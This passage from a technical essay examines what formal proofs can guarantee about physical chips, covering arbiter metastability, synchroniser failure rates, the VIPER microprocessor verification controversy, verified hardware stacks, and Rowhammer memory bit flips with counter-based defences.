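5. A voltage that changes continuously from one region to the other must pass through the invalid ones. So for some gap between the arrivals, the arbiter has not decided by the deadline.

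With a single output voltage, step 5 is the intermediate value theorem from calculus. Marino used a more general theorem from topology, that a continuous function can't split a connected set into two separate pieces. The result holds for a range of gaps, which a later deadline narrows but never eliminates.

As Függer (2022), in *Computing at the border of abstractions*, points out, the hard part is proving that a realistic circuit behaves continuously in the first place. Branicky did this from three premises: the arbiter has a finite size, it behaves the same way each time, and its components have finite gain, meaning that they can't amplify a difference infinitely fast. If two possible states of such a circuit differ by δ, then after a time t they differ by at most

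δe^(Lt)

where L depends on the gain. Suppose the arbiter always decided by the deadline. There would then be two arrival gaps, as close together as anyone likes, that led to opposite decisions. But e^(Lt) is a fixed number at the deadline, so sufficiently similar starting states would still be too similar at the deadline to count as opposite decisions.

Branicky also described an idealised arbiter that does as well as this bound allows. Its state is a number x that starts at 0 and rises at a steady rate of 1 per second while only A has arrived. Once B arrives as well, x grows at a rate of Lx, and the arbiter announces A when x reaches 1. If A arrives ε seconds before B, then x equals ε at B's arrival, and t seconds later it equals εe^(Lt). The decision therefore takes

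t = ln(1/ε)/L

Each time A's lead becomes ten times smaller, the decision takes another 2.3/L seconds. If A and B tie exactly, x stays at 0 forever.

The physical law that the proof takes as a premise is continuity. Lamport calls it the key assumption and writes that physicists have generally required it of any meaningful theory. The proof assumes very little about the device, only that it can give both answers and that the two answers are distinct. It also assumes that the signals from the environment may arrive at any time. The argument does not depend on transistors, threshold voltages or silicon, so it applies to every design, as conservation of energy does to perpetual-motion machines.

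Digital computers are possible because most of their decisions don't satisfy the environment premise. Inside a processor with one clock, circuits read a register only when its voltage has settled in one of two separate ranges. The set of possible inputs is then not connected, so step 2 fails. The problem returns whenever the processor reads a signal from outside.

### Detectors, noise and quantum mechanics

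People who first hear the argument often suggest adding a circuit that detects indecision and picks a default answer. Lamport replies that this circuit must decide whether the first one is undecided, which is another discrete decision about a continuous input. Branicky's proof also covers an arbiter with a third output that means "I don't know", because continuity rules out three separate output regions just as it rules out two.

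Noise doesn't prevent a circuit from being undecided by accident. Real pencils don't stay balanced on razor blades, and Lamport agrees that random vibration makes it impossible to balance the circuit on purpose. But when inputs arrive at random times, noise is as likely to push the circuit towards the balance point as away from it. For any particular history of vibrations, the output still varies continuously with the arrival times, and some arrival times still leave it undecided.

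Quantum mechanics is harder to dismiss because some of its measurements have only discrete results. For example, an electron's spin always comes out as up or down. Lamport imagines an arbiter in which the incoming signal controls a magnet that sets an electron's spin. A second magnet then deflects the electron up or down into one of two detectors. The electron can still pass between the detectors, even though this design seems to force a decision within a bounded time. To know when the electron will arrive, the experimenter must confine it to a limited region at the start. By the uncertainty principle, its speed then has no upper limit, so there is a small chance that it flies too fast for the second magnet to deflect it much.

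This rules out only one quantum arbiter. Lamport says he has no general argument, though he cites a later, more careful analysis of the same apparatus that supports his conclusion. The theorem therefore holds for circuits that obey continuous equations of voltage and current, which engineers use to describe flip-flops, but it is only plausible for all physically possible devices. Lamport also accepts that no experiment could confirm it, because an arbiter that has not decided after a week might still decide within a year. Engineers can still conclude that a decision may occasionally take far longer than expected.

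### Arbiters that wait

An arbiter without a deadline can keep both outputs low until its internal ring has clearly fallen to one side, so it never sends an invalid voltage to the rest of the computer. Mendler and Stroup showed in *Newtonian Arbiters Cannot be Proven Correct* that even this device can't be perfect. Their axioms describe an arbiter that eventually grants one of any competing requests and doesn't withdraw a grant while the request lasts. They proved that any continuous device satisfying these axioms will grant both requests for some pairs. A continuous arbiter that never grants both must therefore break one of these axioms, for instance by leaving some requests waiting forever.

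In practice this loss is tiny. *Proving Newtonian Arbiters Correct, almost surely* (Mitchell, 1996) proved that a simplified arbiter grants some pending request with probability 1 while meeting all the other requirements. The states from which it never decides have a lower dimension than the set of all its states, like a line on a sheet of paper, and a point chosen at random on the sheet has probability 0 of landing on the line.

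Mendler and Stroup were more worried about verification software, which comes with a library of components described by axioms. If the library contains an ideal arbiter and someone also assumes that its outputs respond continuously to its inputs, the axioms contradict each other, just as the axioms describing a short circuit do in the switch model. Each assumption looks harmless on its own. Redesigning the circuit won't remove the contradiction, because it is between a digital specification and the physics of any circuit that might implement it.

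### The time between failures

Most computers run on a fixed clock and can't wait indefinitely. Their designers instead make failures rare. They pass each outside signal through a synchroniser, usually a chain of flip-flops that gives the signal one or more extra clock periods to settle before anything uses it. The standard formula for the average time between failures is

mean time between failures = e^(t/τ) / (T₀ × f_c × f_d)

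Here t is the time allowed for settling, f_c is the clock frequency, and f_d is how many times per second the data changes. T₀ expresses the width of the vulnerable period around each clock tick. The time constant τ is how long a small imbalance takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7), so it corresponds to 1/L in Branicky's arbiter.

As an illustration, let τ and T₀ both be 20 picoseconds, with a 1 GHz clock and data that changes 100 million times a second. The bottom of the fraction is then

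20 × 10⁻¹² × 10⁹ × 10⁸ = 2 million per second

which is roughly how often the flip-flop becomes metastable. If it has 600 picoseconds to settle, the top is e³⁰, or about 10¹³, and the mean time between failures is about 5.3 million seconds, or 62 days. A thousand such chips would have a failure about every hour and a half. Another nanosecond of waiting, roughly one more flip-flop in the chain, multiplies the mean time by e⁵⁰. It becomes about 10²¹ years, far longer than the age of the universe.

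The designer chooses the clock frequency and the settling time, and the outside world determines how often the data changes. τ and T₀ are device premises. Engineers measure them on test circuits or calculate them from transistor properties. *Characterization and Scaling of MOS Flip Flop Performance in Synchronizer Applications* (1979) gives equations for both in terms of threshold voltages and transistor dimensions. It also warns that simulating a metastable flip-flop may test the simulator's numerical methods more than the circuit.

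An error in τ matters because τ is in the exponent. If τ is 25 picoseconds instead of 20, the 62 days shrink to less than four hours. Függer notes that lowering the supply voltage lengthens the settling time, so someone who tampers with the power supply could cause such a change. With the additional nanosecond, however, a τ of 25 picoseconds still gives about 10¹⁴ years. The designer can leave a margin for a parameter that nobody knows exactly, as with the stiffness of the latch's spring.

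The formula also depends on a premise about the environment, that the data changes at times unrelated to the clock, which an adversary might deliberately violate. Lamport writes that a test circuit that looks for moments of indecision can delay an arbiter for milliseconds when it normally decides within a microsecond. In the 62-day example, data changes fall anywhere in a clock period of 1,000 picoseconds. An attacker who could confine them to one picosecond around the critical moment would make failures about a thousand times as frequent, or one every hour and a half. The extra nanosecond would easily compensate for this too, but a designer has to know about the attack to allow for it.

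The secure chip in Tegmark and Omohundro's DNA synthesiser would face the same problem, because a tamper sensor can go off at any point in the clock period. A proof in clocked logic assumes that every register holds a 0 or a 1 whenever another circuit reads it. No design can guarantee this for the register that reads the sensor. The designer can still prove that the chip responds correctly if the register settles in time, and bound the probability that it doesn't.

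### Circuit models that include metastability

A designer who uses an unsuitable model may never learn that the bound is necessary. In *Unfaithful Glitch Propagation in Existing Binary Circuit Models*, Függer, Nowak and Schmid (2013) tested the models behind common timing tools on short-pulse filtration, in which a circuit receives one pulse of any length and its output must never contain a pulse shorter than some minimum. Marino's theorem implies that no physical circuit can do this and settle within a bounded time. Without a time limit, a circuit can do it with a storage ring followed by a buffer that ignores the ring's intermediate voltages.

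Every existing model examined contradicts one of these facts. If each connection only delays its signal by a constant amount, the problem has no solution even with unlimited time. If connections can also suppress short pulses, as in the widely used inertial delay model, the problem can be solved within a bounded time. Someone could therefore design a circuit in the inertial model and correctly prove that it always settles by a deadline, but the theorem would be false of any circuit that could be built.

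The inertial model goes wrong because it deletes pulses below a certain length and passes longer ones unchanged, so the output jumps discontinuously at that length. Suppose instead that a gate's output voltage approaches its final value exponentially, with a time constant of 10 picoseconds, and that the next gate switches at half the supply voltage. Input pulses of 20, 10 and 7 picoseconds then produce output pulses of 18.5, 5.4 and 0.14 picoseconds. As the input pulse shortens toward 6.9 picoseconds, the output pulse shrinks continuously toward zero, so it can be arbitrarily short. Below 6.9 picoseconds, the output voltage never reaches the halfway point and the pulse disappears.

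Függer, Najvirt and colleagues (2014), in *Faithful Glitch Propagation in Binary Circuit Models*, built this behaviour into a model whose signals are still only 0 or 1. The delay of each change depends on how recently the output last changed, and it can become negative, in which case two changes cancel and the pulse vanishes. The delay functions for rising and falling signals, δ↑ and δ↓, must satisfy

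−δ↑(−δ↓(T)) = T

where T is the time since the previous output change. Exponential charging gives functions of this kind. Függer and his co-authors proved that short-pulse filtration is possible in this model without a deadline and impossible with one, exactly as in physical circuits. They called it the first candidate for a faithful model. That caution is appropriate, because agreeing with physics on one problem doesn't guarantee agreement on others.

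Real delays also vary with noise and temperature. *A Faithful Binary Circuit Model with Adversarial Noise* (2020) lets an adversary add a small error to every delay and proves that both results still hold. The errors must stay within a limit, which is another premise that someone has to check for the actual circuit.

A different approach represents metastability as a third value, M, and computes with it. Friedrichs, Lenzen and Függer (2016), in *Metastability-Containing Circuits*, use ordinary logic to stop M from spreading. For example, 1 OR M is 1, because the output is 1 whichever way M eventually settles. Consider a selector that passes on input a when a control bit s is 1 and input b when s is 0. The usual circuit computes

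(s AND a) OR (NOT s AND b)

If a and b are both 1, the output should be 1 whatever s is. But when s is M, both terms are M, and so is the output. Adding a third term, (a AND b), makes the output 1 in this case.

Such a circuit gives a definite guarantee within its model, without waiting for s to settle. It doesn't contradict Marino's result because it still outputs M when a and b differ and s is undecided. Függer suggests using these circuits where the final output is continuous, such as the frequency of an adjustable clock, so an intermediate value does no harm. But a chip still has to wait for a decision if it must either erase its keys or keep them.

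## The VIPER microprocessor and the claim of a proven chip

In the 1980s John Cullyer, Clive Pygott and John Kershaw designed a 32-bit microprocessor called VIPER (Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability) for jobs in which a fault could kill people. They worked at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a research station of the British Ministry of Defence, and planned from the start to have the design formally verified. Promotional material soon described VIPER as the first commercial microprocessor with "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it". That claim led to a public argument, and then a lawsuit, over what anyone can prove about a chip.

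The designers kept VIPER simple so that a proof would be feasible. It has a few registers and a small set of instructions, and it doesn't allow interrupts, the signals that make most processors pause one task to handle another. It halts if it encounters an illegal instruction, if a sum overflows unexpectedly or if its memory takes too long to respond.

### Five levels and the gaps between them

RSRE planned to link the chip to its specification through a series of increasingly detailed descriptions:

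1. The top level gives the effect of each instruction on the memory and registers.
2. The major-state level divides each instruction into phases, such as fetching it from memory and performing the arithmetic.
3. The block model describes units such as the instruction decoder and the arithmetic-logic unit (ALU), and the connections between them.
4. The gate-level design, which the manufacturers Marconi and Plessey produced, builds each block from logic gates.
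5. The chip is the physical object.

NASA commissioned an outside review of the project from Computational Logic, a Texas company that had verified processors of its own. Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, went through the proofs and interviewed both the designers and Avra Cohn, who had done the machine-checked proofs at Cambridge. They found the following:

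| Gap | How far the work got |
|---|---|
| Top level to major states | A hand proof that missed errors, then a complete machine-checked proof |
| Major states to block model | Cohn abandoned this step for technical reasons |
| Top level directly to block model | An unfinished machine-checked proof, whose results the designers inspected |
| Block model to gates | Simulation, without a proof that the tests covered every case |
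| Gates to chip | No proof, only tests of finished chips |

### The finished proof

The top level is a function called NEXT, which takes the state of the machine before an instruction and returns the state after it. At the major-state level the same instruction takes several steps. If the machine begins an instruction at step n and needs d steps to finish it, the theorem says that

state(n + d) = NEXT(state(n))

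For example, a call to a procedure at a fixed address takes four steps. The machine can follow 24 paths through its phases, so Cohn proved the equation for each path and then proved that there were no others.

Cullyer had already done this proof by hand in about three weeks. Cohn's version, in the proof assistant HOL, took about six months and more than a million elementary inferences. It exposed errors that the hand proof had missed. In one, the major-state description checked the legality of the previous instruction instead of the one just fetched.

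None of these errors seems to have reached the chip. The manufacturers were already building it when Cohn started, apparently from different documents. Even a flawless proof about Cohn's documents would therefore have been weak evidence about what the manufacturers built.

The theorem also covered less than its name suggests. Both levels represent the ALU by the same expression, so the proof does not depend on what the ALU does to two numbers. If the definition of addition had accidentally described subtraction, the two levels would still have matched. Cohn wrote that nobody could usefully call VIPER verified based on this result.

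### The block model

The block model does include the arithmetic, but RSRE supplied the model partly as logical functions and partly as a drawing. Cohn had to combine them into one formal description, guessing some of the connections from the names of the wires, and in her first attempt she swapped two names. HOL checked every inference she made from the description, but it could not check the description against the drawing. She deduced plausible-looking results from the faulty description and found the mistake only later, while looking through it unsystematically.

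With the description corrected, Cohn deduced the effect of every instruction on the block model's registers, which took several million inferences. She still had to show that these effects matched the top level, and in *Correctness properties of the Viper block model* (Cohn 1988) she describes the proof as only partially completed.

Addition shows what was missing. Let r and m be two 32-bit words, read as whole numbers from 0 to 2³² − 1. The block model adds them and keeps the lowest 32 bits of the result. The top level first extends each word to 33 bits by repeating its leftmost bit, then adds, then keeps the lowest 32 bits. The two methods agree, for the following reason:

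1. Repeating the leftmost bit adds either 0 or 2³² to a word.
2. The top level's sum is therefore r + m, r + m + 2³² or r + m + 2 × 2³².
3. Keeping the lowest 32 bits means taking the remainder after division by 2³², which is the same for all three.

A person can see this in a minute, but HOL had no library of theorems about bit strings, so somebody would have had to build one. Other instructions had less obvious correspondences. The project had limited money, and Cohn instead gave her results to the designers, who looked through them and found no obvious errors.

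Even a complete proof would have left out some of the features that made VIPER attractive for dangerous jobs. The top level doesn't cover an operator resetting the machine or a memory failing to respond, so Cohn had to assume that neither happened while the processor was carrying out an instruction. These environment premises are explicit conditions in her theorems.

Brock and Hunt also found that the top-level specification defines addition as an operation on strings of bits but never connects those strings to positive and negative whole numbers or explains what the overflow signal means. A programmer couldn't use the specification to prove that a program computes a + b correctly, or that VIPER stops when the answer is too large to store.

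### From blocks to gates

RSRE checked the gates with a method it called intelligent exhaustion. Trying every input on a large circuit takes too long, but often only some of the inputs matter. An AND gate with eight inputs has 256 input combinations. If one input is 0, the output is 0 whatever the others are, so a simulator that allows an "unknown" value can cover all 256 combinations with nine tests. Eight of them set one input to 0 and the rest to unknown, and the ninth sets every input to 1.

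If the circuit gives the specified output in every test, and the tests cover every combination, they amount to a proof by cases about the gate-level model. The method sometimes rejects a correct circuit, because an unknown value can spread further than it should. Pygott reported that the method found design errors that ordinary simulation would almost certainly have missed.

But RSRE never proved that its test patterns, about 6,000 of them, covered every case. It could not apply the method to the whole ALU, because the number of tests needed for an adder's carry signal roughly doubles with each extra bit. Instead, it tested the ALU in four-bit slices and relied on ordinary engineering arguments for the logic that joins them. It also ran the simulations on a version of the block model written in a different language from Cohn's, and no formal theory connected the two languages.

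Brock and Hunt concluded that nobody had formally verified VIPER. They thought its designers had specified it more thoroughly than usual and praised the attempt. Some of the gaps in the verification were avoidable. Hunt's FM8502 processor had a single logical description running from gates to instructions, and its proof covered resets and memories that respond late. In a foreword to the report, Kershaw wrote that RSRE had since repeated the low-level checks on a newer version of VIPER with a better tool. The tool confirmed everything except some comparators, which had too many inputs for it to analyse.

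### What a proof of a chip would have to be

The missing steps could in principle have been finished, but Cohn argued in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989) that the advertised claim would still have been wrong, because a proof relates one description to another. The chain begins with an intention in the designers' minds, which they can write down but cannot prove they wrote down correctly. It ends with the chip, which people can observe and measure but to which they cannot apply rules of inference. Any description of the chip also leaves something out.

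Cohn calls the link between a description and a chip "uncheckable", which is too strong if she means that no evidence can bear on it. Engineers can run a chip and its description on the same inputs and compare the results. A single disagreement would show that one of them is wrong, though Cohn is right that no amount of agreement would prove that the description matches the chip.

Cohn advised anyone who calls a device verified to state which levels of description the proof relates, which behaviours it leaves out, and what it assumes about starting conditions and use. A formal theorem includes its assumptions, but an advertisement can omit them. One advertisement went further, claiming that VIPER's gate-level design had been proven to conform to its specification. Cohn wrote that this could be called a false claim, since she knew of no formal proof at or near that level.

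She also guessed, though she said she was not an expert in reliability, that this kind of design correctness contributed relatively little to the safety of a whole system, which also depends on operators, mechanical parts and communication between people. She didn't think that verifying a design only at an abstract level would make a controller for a very hazardous plant significantly safer.

Kershaw conceded in his foreword that a truly formal proof of correctness is impossible for hardware, because devices wear out and break down and "ultimately physics makes its own rules". When a VIPER breaks down, the device premise that its gates compute AND and NOT becomes false, just as a device premise about the latch became false when its spring softened.

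RSRE had put almost as much effort into guarding against breakdowns as into the design. In VIPER 1A, for example, two processors do the same calculation and both halt if their results differ. As Kershaw pointed out, this works only if the two fail independently. A design mistake would give both the same wrong answer, and the comparison would not detect it. Design proofs and redundancy protect against different faults, so a safety-critical computer needs both.

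### The lawsuit

VIPER's sales depended on the claim that the chip was proven. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie describes how people greeted it as a triumph for British computer science in a field that American hardware dominated. In April 1988 a defence minister told Parliament that he expected VIPER to be used in critical defence equipment from the early 1990s (Hansard 1988).

Charter Technologies, a small English company, had taken a licence to sell VIPER products. When the business disappointed, it sued the Ministry of Defence for allegedly misrepresenting the chip as proved. Charter had helped to spread the claim itself. Cohn found the sentence about a chip that conforms to its specification in a Charter brochure from December 1987, and also on a registration form for an RSRE symposium.

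As of May 1991, none of the ministry's safety-critical systems used VIPER. Hansard (1991) records a minister's statement that theoreticians disagreed about whether VIPER could be called "proved" in a formal mathematical sense. He added that nobody had found an error in its design, and that it remained the best microprocessor available for safety-critical work. He declined to say more because of the legal proceedings.

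No court ruled on the question. MacKenzie (2006), in *Computers and the Sociology of Mathematical Proof*, cites a message of 5 June 1991 from Martyn Thomas, a founder of the software company Praxis, titled "VIPER Lawsuit withdrawn". Charter was in liquidation that month, according to Hansard.

MacKenzie and two colleagues predicted in 1987 that a court would one day have to decide what counts as a mathematical proof. In *Proof and the computer*, MacKenzie (1996) distinguishes two meanings of the word. Logicians mean a formal proof, in which each step follows from earlier ones by an explicit rule, while most mathematicians mean a rigorous argument that convinces other mathematicians. Thomas defended the second meaning in his message, pointing out that the first would leave most of mathematics unproven.

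The broader meaning would have only partly helped the ministry. It might have let Cohn's unfinished comparison for addition count as a proof, since the three-line argument above would satisfy a mathematician. But the ministry would still have lacked an argument that 6,000 test patterns covered every case. Under either meaning, a proof about the gate-level design would have been about a description of the chip rather than the chip itself.

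### Smith on models and Fetzer on causes

Philosophers had raised the same difficulty for software. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), written for a conference on accidental nuclear war, Brian Cantwell Smith recalled that in October 1960 an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack because its radar had picked up the rising moon. The people who specified the system had not considered echoes from the moon, so a proof that the program met its specification would not have prevented the alarm.

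Smith distinguished the relationship between a program and a model of the world, in which an echo might mean a missile, from the relationship between that model and the world. Logic provides a good theory of the first relationship, but there is no comparable theory of the second. A proof of correctness concerns only the first, because programmers write both the program and the specification in the terms of the model. Smith therefore thought "correct" a misleading word, since such proofs establish that a program and a specification are consistent with each other.

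James Fetzer went further in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), an article that Kershaw had in mind when he made his concession. Fetzer's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Definitions fix the behaviour of an abstract machine, so people can prove with certainty what a program does on it.
2. A physical machine produces its results by causes, such as voltages that switch transistors.
3. Only observation can establish that these causes will have the expected effects.
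4. Observation never gives the certainty of a proof.
5. So nobody can prove how a program will perform on a physical machine.

He concluded that program verification as a completely reliable guarantee of performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

Ten computer scientists wrote to the journal that had published Fetzer's article, calling the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and complaining that he had misrepresented their field. Verification experts generally knew that their proofs were about models, but the VIPER brochures had claimed a proof about a chip. Fetzer was therefore attacking a claim that people had made, though it was easier to find in advertisements than in research papers.

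The logician Jon Barwise gave a calmer reply in 1989. He saw the dispute as part of the general question of how mathematics applies to the world. An engineer who calculates that a beam will hold ten tonnes has also proved something about a model of the beam, yet nobody concludes that calculating the strength of beams is impossible in theory. Fetzer could accept the comparison, because he held that applied mathematics in general lacks the certainty of pure mathematics. His conclusion is then no more alarming for programs than for bridges, and engineers have to ask how good the evidence is for each premise.

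A little probability makes this more precise. Suppose a valid proof shows that certain premises imply that a chip adds correctly. The chip then adds correctly in every case in which the premises are true, so

P(the chip adds correctly) ≥ P(all the premises are true)

If the evidence makes it 99.99 per cent likely that the chip's behaviour matches its gate-level description, the chip is at least 99.99 per cent likely to add correctly. Fetzer is right that the probability of a match has to come from observation and never reaches 100 per cent. But his conclusion that verification is impossible follows only if "verify" means "make absolutely certain".

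Without a proof, an engineer would also have to estimate the chance that the gate-level description contains a mistake, and testing is a poor way to find out. There are 2⁶⁴ pairs of 32-bit numbers, so a computer testing a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years to try them all. In 1994 buyers of Intel's Pentium learned that it gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions because a table in the design lacked a few entries. Every chip of that design had the fault, and Intel set aside 475 million dollars to deal with it. Trying to prove the division circuit correct would have exposed the missing entries without any information about silicon. Intel and AMD later used formal verification for arithmetic circuits.

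Selmer Bringsjord offered a more ambitious defence in *A Vindication of Program Verification* (2015). He argued that Fetzer's position refutes itself, roughly because anyone checking Fetzer's argument must use a brain, which is also a physical system that may go wrong. This is a good answer to anyone who demands certainty before calling something a proof, but it doesn't affect the more modest point that a conclusion about a machine needs at least one premise about that machine.

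Fetzer also divided the subject too sharply, into algorithms that people can verify and running programs that they cannot. Many levels of description lie between the two, and Hunt's colleagues had already connected several of them with proofs. Each new proof replaces an assumption such as "the processor works as its manual describes" with a lower-level one that is simpler and much easier to test. Observations of the physical device still have to support the lowest-level assumption, as Fetzer said.

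### How far verified stacks reach

A verified stack is a series of such proofs in which the conclusion at one level is the premise for the next. Computational Logic built an early one in the 1980s, with a verified compiler and assembler for the FM8502. Brock and Hunt later verified a successor, the FM9001, down to a netlist (a list of gates and the wires that connect them). A manufacturer made working chips from that netlist.

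CakeML is a programming language with a compiler that researchers have proved correct in HOL. *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor* (Lööw and colleagues, 2019) introduced a small processor called Silver and combined the proofs about the compiler and the processor into a single theorem. The theorem is that a compiled program running on Silver produces the output its source code specifies, unless it runs out of memory and stops early. This applies to substantial programs, including the compiler itself.

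This theorem is about Silver as written in Verilog, a language for describing registers and the logic between them. Lööw and his colleagues ran their programs on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic users can configure after manufacture. They got from the Verilog to the FPGA with the chip maker's software, which they had not verified. In *Lutsig* (2021), Lööw extended the chain of proofs by verifying a compiler that turns Verilog into a netlist for such chips. Other software still has to assign each component in the netlist to a place on the chip and connect the components.

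*Integration Verification across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (Erbsen and colleagues, 2021) uses a different example, a light that people switch on and off over a network. One theorem covers its program, compiler and processor, and limits the commands the processor may send to the light. The proof does not describe anything beyond the processor's external connections, including the wiring, power supply and bulb, so it cannot guarantee that the bulb will light.

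Athalye and colleagues came closer to the secure chip that Tegmark and Omohundro need. *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (2024) verifies small devices that hold secret keys, including one that signs certificates. Its proofs describe the wires on every tick of the clock, so they also rule out leaking secrets through how long an operation takes. But they describe the wires only as 0s and 1s, so they don't rule out an attacker learning secrets by measuring the chip's power consumption or radio emissions.

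Researchers have also begun to verify processors that companies intend to use. Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge, describes proofs about Morello, an experimental version of the Arm architecture that restricts which parts of memory a program can reach. These proofs concern the instruction set, so they apply to Arm's processor only if it implements the instruction set correctly.

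*Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (Ploix and colleagues, 2025) supplies that missing step for a smaller processor with similar protections. It proves that the design always exchanges the same data with memory as the instruction set specifies, provided that the design and the specification start in the same state. Tom Melham, who worked on hardware verification at Cambridge alongside Cohn, co-wrote it. In the 1980s Cohn took six months to connect two abstract descriptions of a much simpler machine. The 2025 proof reaches the register-transfer description, from which software generates the gates.

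Most verified stacks still stop at that description or at the netlist just below it. Below that level, chip companies use automatic tools to check whether the generated gates compute the same function as the registers and logic they came from. These tools can be very reliable, but few have themselves been verified, and the same is true of the software that turns gates into a physical layout.

Every proof in clocked logic also assumes that signals settle before the next tick. Engineers check this by adding up the delays along each path and comparing the total with the clock period. If the slowest path takes 900 picoseconds and the clock ticks every 1,000, the assumption holds with 100 picoseconds to spare. The delays come from simulations of individual gates, which rely on fitted compact models such as BSIM, not from a proof.

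## Memory chips whose bits flip when neighbouring rows are used

Proofs about processors usually treat memory as a table of values in which an entry changes only when something writes to that entry. This is a device premise, and it is sometimes false for dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the main memory of most computers. A program that keeps using one row of memory cells can change bits in nearby rows that it has no permission to touch. Engineers call this effect Rowhammer.

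*Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) divides the broken premise into two parts: a read should not change data anywhere, and a write should change data only at the address written. Operating systems keep programs apart by giving them different addresses, so their security depends on both parts. Rowhammer breaks no law of physics, because the charge that stores the bits leaks in ways that electromagnetism and quantum theory allow.

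### How a memory cell loses its bit

A DRAM cell has one transistor and a capacitor that stores a bit as charge. A wire called the wordline controls all the transistors in a row. To read the row, the chip opens it by raising the wordline's voltage, which connects each capacitor to a bitline, a wire shared by a column of cells. Amplifiers at the ends of the bitlines detect the charge and then restore it, because reading drains the cells. Lowering the voltage closes the row. Each opening of a row is called an activation.

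The transistors never switch off completely, so charge leaks even from rows that nobody uses. The chip must therefore refresh every row, by activating it and restoring its charge, at least once every 64 milliseconds, or every 32 in DDR5, the current generation of main memory. This makes up for ordinary leakage. But each activation of a neighbouring row makes the cells leak slightly faster, and a bit flips if its cell loses too much charge before the next refresh.

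Part of the extra leakage comes from charge traps, which are defects in the silicon and at its boundary with the insulating oxide. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) describes how traps near a neighbouring wordline capture electrons while the wordline is on and release them when it switches off. Some of these electrons drift into the cell and can turn a 1 into a 0. The wordline on the cell's other side pulls electrons out of the cell, and some do not return, which can turn a 0 into a 1.

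Kim and colleagues gave three reasons why bits flip more easily in denser chips. A smaller cell holds less charge, so a smaller loss can flip its bit. Cells that are closer together interact more strongly. Manufacturing also varies more at small sizes, which produces more cells that are unusually easy to disturb.

### Measurements from 2014 to 2026

Kim and colleagues tested 129 memory modules, the small circuit boards that carry DRAM chips, from the three major manufacturers. They found errors in 110 of them (85 per cent), including every module made in 2012 or 2013. Bits in the most sensitive row flipped after about 139,000 activations of a neighbouring row. At roughly 50 nanoseconds each, these take about 7 milliseconds, well within the refresh period. As a control, they read one address repeatedly without closing its row, and no bits flipped, so the errors came from opening and closing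 the row, not from reading it. Manufacturers had known since the first commercial DRAM chip that cells could disturb each other, but their tests for this had missed the fault in these modules.

The threshold, the smallest number of activations that flips a bit, then fell sharply. *From Fleet to Lab* (Taneja and Qureshi, 2026) reports that it had reached 4,800 by 2020 and that recent measurements of DDR5 chips range from 5,000 to 12,000. The 2014 figure counts activations of one neighbouring row, while the later ones count activations of each of two, so the comparison isn't exact.

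Graphics processors use a different kind of DRAM, and until recently nobody had shown that it was vulnerable. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) produced eight bit flips on an NVIDIA A6000 and showed that such flips could reduce the accuracy of machine-learning models by up to 80 per cent. *GPUThor* (2026) reported up to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier work on GPUs. NVIDIA recommends switching on error correction, which stores extra bits so that the memory can repair a small number of flips in each word, but *GPUThor* found this insufficient. A GPU in Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme might check a program's safety proof and then run a slightly different program, because some of the program's bits had flipped after the check.

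### Counters in the memory standard

Manufacturers built chips with defences meant to spot heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours. They kept the details secret, and researchers found ways around the defences. In April 2024 an update to the DDR5 standard introduced a more systematic defence, per-row activation counting (PRAC). *Chronus* (2025) noted that no earlier work had rigorously analysed PRAC's security.

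With PRAC, every row has a counter stored in extra memory cells, and the chip adds one to it each time the row is activated. When a counter reaches a set limit, the chip alerts the memory controller, the circuit that sends it commands. According to *QPRAC* (2025), the controller may then continue activating rows for only 180 nanoseconds before it must give the chip time to refresh the neighbours of heavily used rows. Updating the counter adds 20 nanoseconds to the time needed to close a row and prepare for the next one, according to *Per-Row Activation Counting on Real Hardware* (2025). *CnC-PRAC* (2025) reports an average slowdown of up to 10 per cent in earlier designs.

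The standard leaves some important choices to the chip's designers, such as which row to deal with first when several need attention. *When Mitigations Backfire* (2025) reports that designs which deal with rows in order of arrival are vulnerable. *Loaded Dice* (2026) cites two better designs, which protect chips even with thresholds below 100. But cloud companies have begun to reuse memory from retired servers, so Taneja and Qureshi expect today's vulnerable DDR5 modules to remain in use for perhaps another decade. They therefore want the memory controller to provide the protection.

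### Proving that a defence works

A proof that a defence is secure has to show that no row can reach the threshold before its neighbours are refreshed. The following example uses Taneja and Qureshi's figures for a DDR5 chip. Its premises are:

- Threshold: no bit in a row flips while each neighbouring row has had fewer than 3,000 activations since the row's last refresh.
- Distance: an activation disturbs only the two rows next to it.
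- Refresh: the ordinary refresh reaches every row at least once every 32 milliseconds.

Suppose first that each row has a counter. When a counter reaches 1,500, the defence immediately refreshes the two neighbouring rows and sets the counter back to zero. It also resets all the counters every 32 milliseconds. Let A and B be neighbouring rows. The proof that A cannot flip a bit in B goes as follows:

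1. Two consecutive refreshes of B are at most 32 milliseconds apart, so the general reset happens at most once between them.
2. Before the reset, A can have at most 1,499 activations, because the 1,500th would refresh B.
3. After the reset, A can have at most 1,500, the last of which refreshes B.
4. The total is at most 2,999, which is below the threshold.

The same argument applies to B's other neighbour, so no bit in B flips. If the defence allows a few more activations before it refreshes B, as PRAC does, the designer has to set the limit slightly below 1,500.

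A chip's rows are divided among banks, each of which can have only one row open at a time. A bank in this example has about 131,000 rows, too many for the controller to keep a separate count of how often each one opens. Taneja and Qureshi calculate that a method called Misra-Gries needs only 416 counters, because a bank can open rows at most about 620,000 times in 32 milliseconds. The controller keeps a table of 416 rows with their counts, and one spare count for all the other rows. When a row in the table opens, its count goes up by one. When any other row opens, the spare count goes up by one if it is lower than every count in the table. If the spare count equals the lowest count in the table, the new row replaces a row with that count and takes over its count, plus one.

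Each activation therefore adds exactly one to the sum of the 417 counts. The spare count never exceeds any of the others, so it is always less than

620,000 / 417 ≈ 1,487

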